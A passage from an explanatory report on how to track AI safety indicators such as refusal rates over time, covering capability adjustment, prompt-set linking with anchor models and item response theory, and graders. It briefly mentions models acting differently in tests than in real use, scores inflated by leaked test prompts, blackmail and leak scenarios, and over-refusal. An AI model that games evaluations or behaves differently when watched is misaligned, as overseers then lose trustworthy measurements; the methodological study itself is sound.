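A fall of 0.51 in logs is about 40% a year, and a fall of 0.07 is about 7%. The 95% interval for the first is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89. The average model on sale had become slightly more expensive but had gained 1.46 standard deviations of capability over the period, so the entire hedonic fall came from the capability term.

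Nearly all of the index's movement came when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall. In September the index dropped by 0.23 as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data, while listings priced in both months contributed a rise of 0.001. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, and starting the series one month later would have lowered the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The rate therefore reflects a few releases and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

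*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found the same pattern. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year through the entry of new models, while the prices of continuing models did not fall. The two studies share some public sources, so they aren't fully independent, but both found that matched models miss most of the price change in this market, a problem that hedonic adjustment solves.

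Another problem with adjusting for capability is that the answer depends on the capability scale. Capability estimates contain errors, and Zhu tried three ways of dealing with them. The main one, plausible values, runs the regression on 20 random draws of each model's likely capability, which tends to push the coefficient towards zero. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month. The third treats the estimates as exact.

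Zhu also checked the anchors. If the questions from a benchmark leak into training data, later models will score higher on it than their capability warrants. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test behaved differently for models from different years, which is what leaked questions would produce, although other differences between the years might explain it. Removing those six and refitting the scale had these effects on the annual fall:

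| Treatment of error | Fall with all ten anchors | Fall without the six | Coefficient with all ten | Coefficient without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The ranking of the models barely changed. The two versions of the scale had a rank correlation of 0.998, yet under the last two treatments the measured fall in prices dropped by more than half. (Under plausible values the drop was smaller and could be due to chance.)

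This is possible because a regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose two models on sale in the same month have log prices that differ by 1.0. If the scale places them one standard deviation apart, the coefficient on capability is 1.0. If it places them two apart, in the same order, the coefficient is only 0.5. If the average capability of the models on sale then rises by 1.5 standard deviations on either scale, the index deducts 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Removing the six anchors had much the same effect. The average gain in capability hardly changed, but the coefficient roughly halved.

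An operator who used an existing capability scale to adjust a safety dashboard would also take on that scale's weaknesses. For example, if questions from a mathematics benchmark leaked, the adjusted safety trend could change even though no safety result had. The usual reassurance, that two capability scales rank the models in the same order, wouldn't rule this out.

Zhu's first version reported a fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live pages instead of archived ones. The median price change was zero for the 203 models priced in both July and August, so the sharp fall in August came from the change of source.

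### A refusal has no price

The hedonic method is better justified for prices than it could be for safety. If a regression predicts that a two-year-old type of computer would cost £300 today, a shopper can probably find one for roughly that, and Pakes's argument about compensation follows. A regression on refusal rates would predict how often a model as capable as those of 2024 would refuse today. Nobody trades refusals against capability in a market, so the regression can't show what either is worth. It can only describe whether newer models refuse more than equally capable older ones.

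Even that description may not give people the comparison they want. Equally capable models from different years are often different kinds of product, since this year's budget model may match last year's flagship. Two of the entrants that moved Zhu's index most were small, cheap "nano" models. A capability-adjusted safety indicator would partly compare old flagships with new budget models, so customers who moved from one flagship to the next would learn little from it.

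The effects of time and capability are also hard to separate. In Zhu's data, the rank correlation between capability and release date was 0.88. The regression can distinguish the two effects only by using models of different capability from the same period. If every new model were more capable than every old one, the "same capability" comparison would be an extrapolation. Pakes's argument would fail in a similar way if nothing like the old product were still on sale.

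A more basic objection is that capability may be the reason for the improvement. A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request that is disguised as fiction or split into innocent-looking parts. If the rise of 0.30 in the earlier example came entirely from such recognition, users gained all of that protection, and reporting only the adjusted rise of 0.05 would hide most of it. Adjusting for capability would then be like adjusting for blood pressure when testing whether a blood-pressure drug prevents heart attacks.

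Capability can also make each failure worse. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful prompts and its successor only 5%, but the successor's answers are three times as useful to an attacker. If each of the old model's answers counts as 1 unit of harm, the harm from 100 prompts rises from 10 to 15 even though the refusal rate has improved. Hedonic adjustment doesn't correct for this. A positive coefficient on capability raises the refusal rate expected of more capable models, but the size of that increase depends on how refusal varies with capability, not on the damage a capable model can do. An operator who wants to include the damage needs to score how harmful each answer is.

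Lack of capability can distort the labels as well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on tasks that call for one-letter or one-word answers. Some of the models then answered harmful questions with a meaningless letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe. By contrast, AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Lack of capability can therefore make a model look dangerous on one test and harmless on another. Separate labels for incoherent answers and failed attempts would address this better than a regression.

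### How closely do safety scores track capability?

The strongest argument for adjusting comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Their title is their word for presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the single weighted combination that best separated the models, and correlated it with the results of common safety tests. The signs below are set so that a positive correlation means more capable models did better on safety:

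| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So people could learn little from a rising score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA that they couldn't have learned from an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capabilities. They also noted that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, and that an improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. For example, people benefit from hearing fewer falsehoods even if the model improved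 only because it became more capable.

Those models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are long out of date, and later evidence is more mixed. *PropensityBench (2025)* reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings from user votes and their safety. *LPS-Bench (2026)* found that more capable models were generally safer at planning long computer tasks, particularly among proprietary models. In *HEARSAYBENCH (2026)*, a test built around human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Two similar upgrades within the Gemini family added about 0.6 points of capability and raised safety by 0.11 or less.

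The relationship can also reverse between generations. *The Granularity Gap (2026)* measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71), but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). A regression pooling both generations would estimate a coefficient that was wrong for each.

Wang and colleagues show how much the correlation between capability and behaviour depends on which behaviour is measured and which models are sampled. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). With about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34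 for resisting jailbreaks, though chance could explain both changes.

Correlations from small samples are especially unreliable. One measure is the share of harmless records of agents' actions that a model correctly recognises as harmless. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for 20. On the same records, balanced accuracy, which carries the same information as Youden's J, had a correlation of 0.71 with that test. Adjusting for capability could therefore remove much of a trend in J but almost none of a trend in over-refusal, and a dashboard with a dozen models would have too few to estimate either effect with any confidence.

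A model's developer may matter more to its safety ranking than its capability does. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety ranking and more than half in the other. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was close to zero on average. If the most careful developers also build the most capable models, a regression that omits the developer will attribute the effect of their care to capability, and the adjustment will then remove part of the effect of safety training from the indicator.

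The robot study by Nakao and Takemoto is probably the closest safety equivalent of Zhu's regression, because it controlled for model size when comparing release dates. Larger open-weight models tended to have fewer violations (a correlation of −0.357). But size is a poor measure of capability, since a new model usually outperforms an old one of the same size. The study therefore doesn't show whether newer models are safer than equally capable older ones.

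With so little agreement on the coefficient, an operator can't responsibly pick one value. For the rise of 0.30 in log-odds with a one-unit gain in capability, the choice decides the conclusion:

| Coefficient | Adjusted change |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | +0.55 |
| 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 |

### Which figure to publish

Adjustment is worth trying when the question is whether safety work achieves anything beyond what general progress brings, which a rise in the unadjusted indicator can't show. A funder of safety research might ask this question, and so might a regulator who suspects that a developer is taking credit for safety gains that came from training a larger model.

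Most readers want to know how the available models behave, and the unadjusted figure is the right one for that purpose. An adjusted figure can improve when behaviour gets worse. Suppose a fourth model joins period 2 of the earlier example, with capability of −1 and log-odds of 1.30. It refuses less than any other model in that period and lowers the mean result from 1.70 to 1.60. But mean capability also falls, from 1 to 0.5, so with the coefficient held at 0.25 the adjusted rise increases from 0.05 to 0.075. This happens because the new model refuses more than the regression predicts for a model with such low capability.

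The operator should probably publish both figures, with the unadjusted one as the headline and the adjusted one as a labelled analysis beneath it. It should also publish the change in mean capability and the coefficient with its margin of error, so that anyone can redo the subtraction. Zhu recommends publishing the range of results across different treatments of error, and the operator could add a second capability scale built from different benchmarks. If the adjusted change is positive on one scale and negative on the other, the operator should say that the data don't show whether equally capable models have become safer.

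Operators who find a regression too opaque could sort the models into three or four capability bands and publish the average refusal rate in each. Kitagawa's formula then splits the change in the overall rate into changes within bands and changes in the share of models in each band. The bands still depend on a capability scale, and models within a band still differ in capability, but a reader can see which models the operator is comparing.

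## How can the test prompts be replaced without breaking the series?

The methods so far mostly depend on an operator being able to keep using the same prompts. But prompts, like models, eventually have to be replaced, and the new ones may be harder, in which case the same model would refuse fewer of them.

### Why prompts wear out

Some older safety tests are saturated, meaning that nearly every model now passes them. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time across 1,000 hostile dialogues. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the top models on Math-500, a mathematics test, scored within 1 point of each other, while the standard error of a difference between two models was about 3.4 points. That study covered 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had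 high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Refreshing the questions only partly solves the problem. LiveBench, whose makers do this regularly, was even more saturated than Math-500.

Questions chosen to be hard don't stay hard for long. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge of Taiwan with questions on which the models available on 24 August 2026 were meant to score between 47% and 75%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The test still separated good models from bad ones, but the description of its difficulty was no longer accurate.

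Prompts can also leak into training data. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that some models scored sharply lower on problems published after their training data ended, and that filters that look for matching text can miss a paraphrased copy of a test. A model trained on leaked safety prompts may learn to refuse those particular requests without getting any better at recognising similar ones. Some prompts are also out of date. A set written for chatbots can't show whether an agent with access to someone's email account will send fraudulent invoices.

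If the prompts stay fixed, any change in the results must come from something else. Price statisticians make the same argument for a fixed basket of goods. A basket fixed for ten years gives a clean comparison but includes things that households no longer buy. Changing the basket every month keeps it relevant but brings back chain drift. Unlike a product, an old prompt never goes off sale, so an operator can keep it for as long as it is useful. But a prompt can stop being useful once people have seen it, whereas recording the price of a washing machine doesn't change that price.

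### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The best-known warning about changing a test comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Between 1984 and 1986, the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds fell too sharply to be credible, as Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*. The scores of 9-year-olds fell less, and those of 13-year-olds rose slightly.

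NAEP staff members Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in how the test was put together and given, but couldn't estimate their effect from the available data. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members of an expert panel also blamed these changes. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that the declines were real.

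NAEP then ran further tests in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that the fall probably came from changing the context of the 1984 questions, which had moved to different places in the booklets and appeared beside different questions. Chall wasn't entirely wrong, though. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that reading did decline slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, although the researchers didn't fully understand why. NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend report. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended that new questions count towards long-term trends only after two consecutive assessments had used them.

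The NAEP trend rested on questions that had been used before. An operator who keeps a few old prompts to join two versions of a test could make the same mistake by presenting them differently. Sending every prompt in a fresh session removes the effect of neighbouring prompts, because the model then has no record of them. But moving an old prompt into a longer conversation, or adding a system prompt like the one that transformed Nova Pro's results, could easily distort the comparison just as much.

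NAEP's lasting solution was to run two programmes. The main assessment follows current ideas about what children should learn, while the smaller Long-Term Trend assessment still takes its content from objectives written for the tests of 1979–80 and 1981–82. When NAEP has to change its procedures, it usually runs a bridge study, in which it gives the assessment under the old and new procedures at the same time and treats any difference in scores as the effect of the change. A bridge study in 2004 found differences of only a few points, so the long-term series continued. In the early 1990s the content of the main assessment changed so much that NAEP started new trend lines instead.

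If a measure stays constant, its content gets old. The original mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and NAEP's governing board eventually suspended the long-term science assessment because so much of its content was out of date. Haertel also notes that the two programmes' trends don't quite match where they overlap. A dashboard's operator could copy this arrangement cheaply by running a small frozen set of prompts beside a main set that is updated, but should expect the two trend lines to disagree at times.

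### Joining two prompt sets through shared models

The equivalent of a bridge study on a dashboard is to give some models both sets of prompts. These models are anchors. Suppose three of them refuse the following shares of harmful prompts:

| | Old set | New set | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 77% | 13 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Model C | 60% | 36% | 24 | 0.98 |
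| **Average** | | | **19** | **0.98** |

A new model then refuses 55% of the new set. The operator wants to estimate its refusal rate on the old set without testing it there, because the old prompts may have leaked. Adding the average gap of 19 percentage points gives 74%. In log-odds, 55% is 0.20, and adding 0.98 gives 1.18, which converts back to about 77%.

The log-odds answer is better here because the gap is nearly the same for all three anchors. In percentage points, the gap almost doubles from the strictest model to the most permissive, so the average doesn't describe any of them well. The two methods differ more near 0% and 100%. For a model that refuses 90% of the new set, adding 19 points gives an impossible 109%, while the log-odds method gives 96%.

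A link adds its own error. With 100 prompts in each set and independent responses, the average gap in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.2. The new model's linked result of 77% then has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 4 for a direct test on the old prompts. The increase is small, but every later model's result depends on the same link. If the estimated gap is 0.2 too large, all of them will look safer than they are, and averaging over more new models won't remove the error.

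### How many anchors are enough?

Adding a constant gap assumes that the new set is harder by the same amount for every model. An operator can check this by fitting a line through the anchors:

$$g(\text{new score})=\alpha+\beta\,g(\text{old score})$$

Here *g* is the chosen scale, such as log-odds. If the slope *β* is 1, a constant gap is enough. In the example above, the slope is almost exactly 1 in log-odds and about 1.34 in points.

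Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, ran this check on "time horizons", a well-known measure of AI progress published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR revised its set of tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1, and Costa found seven models with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's time horizon is twice another's on the old tasks, it would be expected to be about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. Over five doublings, growth of 32 times on the old version corresponds to about 65 times on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series with a constant ratio could therefore mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress.

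The interval only just excludes 1, and seven models are too few to establish whether the slope differs from 1. Costa calculates that this design would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models with the same noise and spread of scores, which is more than many dashboards test in total. If the shared models' scores were twice as spread out, roughly a quarter as many would be enough, so an operator should choose some very strict models and some very permissive ones instead of several near the average.

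The scale matters as well. Costa repeated the exercise for six models with scores on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (position on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

A constant gap seems to fit the results well on the first two scales but poorly on the others. MMLU-Pro also has different kinds of questions and more answer options, so even a slope of 1 wouldn't show that the two tests measure the same thing.

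### Item response theory and anchor prompts

Linking through models uses only each model's overall score. Item response theory goes down to the individual prompt. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model *m* refuses prompt *j* as

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

*θ* is the model's trait, here its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and *b* is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model refuses half the time. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the probability of refusal changes around that point. If *θ* is one unit above *b*, the model refuses 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. Software estimates all the traits and prompt parameters together from a table of which models refused which prompts.

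The log-odds of refusal are *a*(*θ* − *b*). If all the prompts have the same discrimination and those within each set are equally difficult, moving to a harder set lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. The constant gap in the earlier example depends on both conditions.

With this model the operator can also link two sets of prompts through anchor prompts, which stay in the test when the others change. Suppose *a* is 1 throughout and the anchors have a known difficulty of 1. A new AI model refuses half of them, so its *θ* is 1. It refuses only 27% of the new prompts, which is −1 in log-odds, so their difficulty must be 2. Another AI model that has seen only the new prompts, and refuses half of them, has a *θ* of 2. It can go on the same chart as models tested only on the old set, although they have no prompt in common.

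*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchors in this way. For each category, it fixes the scale with prompts that at least one model in a reference panel passes between 20% and 80% of the time. If a later model is too strong or too weak for these prompts, a search procedure generates new ones near that model's limit and places them on the same scale. Prompts of medium difficulty are the most useful because the information a response gives about *θ* is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* equal to 1, one prompt that a model refuses half the time gives as much information as about 13 prompts that it refuses 98% of the time.

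Anchor models have a practical advantage over anchor prompts, because an operator can usually give both the old and the new prompts to as many models as it likes. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that human test-takers can rarely answer every question, so examiners have to rely on smaller and less dependable sets of anchors. Unlike a child who sits two papers, a model with fixed weights also doesn't get tired or learn from the first set.

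Item response theory can also separate models at the top of a saturated test, but the differences may not be fully reliable. On the 1,000 hostile dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that the 67 models scoring above 95% had trait estimates from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 99.9% means one, so the gap between those two is real. But at the very top, a single response can change a model's trait estimate by a large amount.

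### When an anchor changes its difficulty

Anchor prompts work only if their difficulty stays the same from one model generation to the next. Suppose that between generations the log-odds of refusal rise by 0.5 for each of four anchors but by 2.5 for a fifth, perhaps because the fifth leaked. The average rise is 0.9 with the fifth anchor and 0.5 without it. An operator who kept it would overstate how much the models had improved, and therefore how hard the new prompts are.

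Testing companies monitor their questions for drift. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends methods such as CUSUM, a running total of the differences between expected and actual results. If models refuse a prompt slightly more often than predicted every month, no single month will stand out, but the total will keep growing. Examiners can then recalibrate the question instead of discarding it. NAEP did this in 1994 with three of the 195 questions in its long-term reading assessment, treating them as new because they no longer behaved as before.

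Sometimes a whole class of prompts shifts. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of AI agents, adds a term for hard tasks attempted by later models:

$$\text{log-odds}=\theta_m-b_i+\delta\,(\text{later model})\,(\text{hard task})$$

Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The study estimates each model's general ability without using the hard tasks, so *δ* measures any success on them beyond what that ability predicts. If a new model's ability implies a 40% success rate on hard tasks and *δ* is 0.5, the actual rate will be about 52%. On a dashboard, a similar term could show whether new models have improved on disguised requests more than their results on plain ones would suggest.

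Prompts can also favour particular developers. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions on which one model family did better than another of equal ability. They removed the half of each benchmark with the largest such differences, while keeping the mix of topics and difficulty roughly the same. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% after removing questions at random. No family gained consistently. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, but the same could easily happen with refusals, since developers train their models under different policies. After replacing its prompts, an operator should put little weight on small differences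 between developers.

None of these checks can detect a shift that affects all the anchors equally. If every anchor leaked and refusals of each rose by 0.5, the data would look the same as if the models had become safer. Even a shift that affects only some anchors can be hard to resolve, as it was in Zhu's price study. Outsiders can't run these checks unless operators publish the result for every model on every prompt, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges.

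The published figures should include the uncertainty in the link, whichever anchors remain. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes one way to do this. The statistician repeats the link many times, each time with slightly different plausible values for the questions' parameters, and includes the spread of the results in the margin of error.

### Joining whole benchmarks

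Linking can also work without any results for individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied nearly the same formula to entire benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The researchers estimated these values from 1,324 published scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. To strengthen these links, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

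The data determine only relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Harder benchmarks separate the two models much more. The research group Epoch AI continues the series as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

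The method takes little work because it reuses existing results, but it also carries over their faults, such as differences in how people ran the tests. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say isn't true. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Even with this assumption, the formula explained an average of about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

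### Why one safety scale fails

A single number works much less well for safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 prompts. They estimated a separate trait for each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors using the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

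| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). A single score would therefore combine some measures that move in opposite directions and others that are unrelated.

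This causes trouble for linking, because a new prompt set can change the mix. Suppose the score is the share of correct responses, and an operator goes from a set in which half the prompts are harmful to one in which three quarters are:

| | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Permissive model | 50% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

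The strict model and the permissive model both score 70% on the old set. The new set appears 10 points easier if the strict model is the anchor, and 10 points harder if the permissive model is. No formula can convert the old score into the new one, because the old score combines results on harmful and harmless prompts. The operator has to link the two kinds of prompt separately.

The three factors are less certain than the failure of the single scale. One standard criterion supported two factors instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor are the only two graded by matching phrases, so that factor may partly reflect the grading method.

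Even one benchmark can measure several things. The research institute Ai2 fitted a similar model to 100 open-weight models and found that HarmBench's copyright prompts, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than its other prompts. Replacing them with prompts about new hazards would change what the score measures as well as how hard the test is.

### Shorter tests and swapped models

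Item response theory also reduces the number of prompts needed to test anchor models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each factor. The three tests used less than 2% of the full suite, yet they ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full suite did, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. They were clearly better than 25 random prompts for the first two factors, but only slightly better for contextual harm.

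Adaptive tests, which choose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses, needed even fewer prompts. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks, so careful selection matters mainly when the test is very short. The prompts chosen for a short test because they best separate today's models may also become useless once every model refuses them.

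Estimates for single prompts can be unreliable when there are so few models. When the researchers fitted the statistical model separately to two halves of their sample, the 25 AdvBench prompts that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. After they added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the figure rose to 68%.

An anchor model has to be the same model each time, and an operator can't assume that with a hosted service. Overall scores are a weak check because different models can have similar ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 that a 40-prompt test couldn't tell apart on any benchmark. But the models in those pairs typically gave different results on 1,052 individual prompts, and on at least 284 in every case. The pattern of results across prompts can therefore help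 identify a model. When the researchers retested 16 hosted models on 500 selected prompts, they correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct identities. They also found two listings that appeared to be the same model under different names. An operator who stores each anchor's responses can run this check before every link.

### Measuring the past again

Unlike a price collector, who can't return to last year's shops to try a better way of comparing washing machines, the operator of a dashboard can often run a new test on old models. If an old model is still available and the settings are the same, its results will be what they would have been on its release day. The operator can then replace the old figures with new measurements, without having to link the old series to the new one.

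*The Moving Target* compares three successive generations from each of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All twelve models took the same five trust benchmarks, each in three wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored responses. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above what chance would produce. Every generation got the same prompts, so new questions can't explain the change.

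Old models can also help detect leaks. Suppose models trained before the old prompts were published refuse 80% of both the old prompts and a fresh set, while a recent model refuses 95% of the old prompts but only 85% of the fresh ones. The two sets are equally hard for models that have seen neither, so the recent model's extra 10 points on the old prompts probably come from leakage, or from training aimed at prompts of that style. The real improvement is nearer to 5 points than 15.

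The fresh prompts have to be chosen fairly, though. Suppose an old model and a current one each refuse 80% of 1,000 candidate prompts, and their failures are unrelated. To make the test difficult, the operator keeps only the 200 prompts that the current model answered. If both models respond the same way again, the current one will score 0% on the new set and the old one about 80%, although they are equally strict. Operators who write prompts to defeat the latest models will likewise make older models look too safe by comparison. They could avoid this by selecting prompts with models that don't appear on the dashboard.

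The main limit is that many old models are no longer available to test on the new prompts. Suppose a dashboard tested ten models in 2025. Five open-weight models each refused 60% of the old prompts and five hosted models each refused 80%, so the average was 70%. By 2027 the hosted models have been retired. The open-weight models refuse 45% of the new prompts, and the models on sale in 2027 refuse 55% on average. Comparing the two figures suggests that refusals have risen by 10 percentage points since 2025, but the 45% covers only the open-weight models, which refused less than the hosted ones in 2025.

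The operator can fill the gap with a link, which applies the open-weight models' change in score to the hosted models. The open-weight models fell from 60% to 45%, a drop of 0.61 in log-odds. The same drop takes the hosted models from 80% to about 69%, which puts the 2025 average on the new prompts at about 57%. With this estimate, the apparent rise of 10 points becomes a fall of 2.

Costa recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight models for purposes like this. But the calculation assumes that the new prompts are harder by the same amount for hosted models as for open-weight ones. The operator can check this by giving both sets of prompts to hosted models that are still on sale, as long as the old prompts haven't leaked to them. If the gap for those models is also about 0.6, the estimate is reasonable. If it is 1.2, the retired models would probably have refused about 55% of the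 new prompts. The 2025 average would then have been 50%, and the trend to 2027 would be a rise of 5 points after all.

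## What if the meaning of a refusal, the grader or the models' response to testing changes?

Linking an old prompt set to a new one means assuming that a refusal means the same thing in both periods, that the grader identifies refusals the same way, and that models behave in tests much as they do elsewhere. These assumptions have become less reliable because developers have changed how their models handle risky requests, operators replace their graders, and newer models are better at telling tests from real use.

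### Partial help instead of refusal

Older OpenAI models such as o3 learned to either answer or refuse each risky request, based largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how brittle this was. When a question about igniting fireworks from a distance read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered it in full, but it refused when the same question began "Tell me how".

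With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details (the safe completion), and a polite refusal that suggests alternatives. Its reward for a response is

$$r=h\times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody. A cautious partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards answers of that kind.

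This can lower a refusal rate while harm falls. Suppose a model and its successor each receive 100 harmful prompts:

| Response | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 50 |
| Safe partial help | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe help | 20 | 10 |

The refusal rate drops by 30 points even though the number of unsafe answers halves. Youden's J drops by the same amount if the treatment of harmless prompts stays the same.

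OpenAI's own results support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. Because these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, so more useful answers must have replaced many bare refusals.

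The graders judged safety against OpenAI's content policy, which the company had rewritten to allow general overviews of subjects such as how car thieves work. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the new definition of a safe answer. But the definition probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who never saw the policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

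### A scale or a yes-or-no label?

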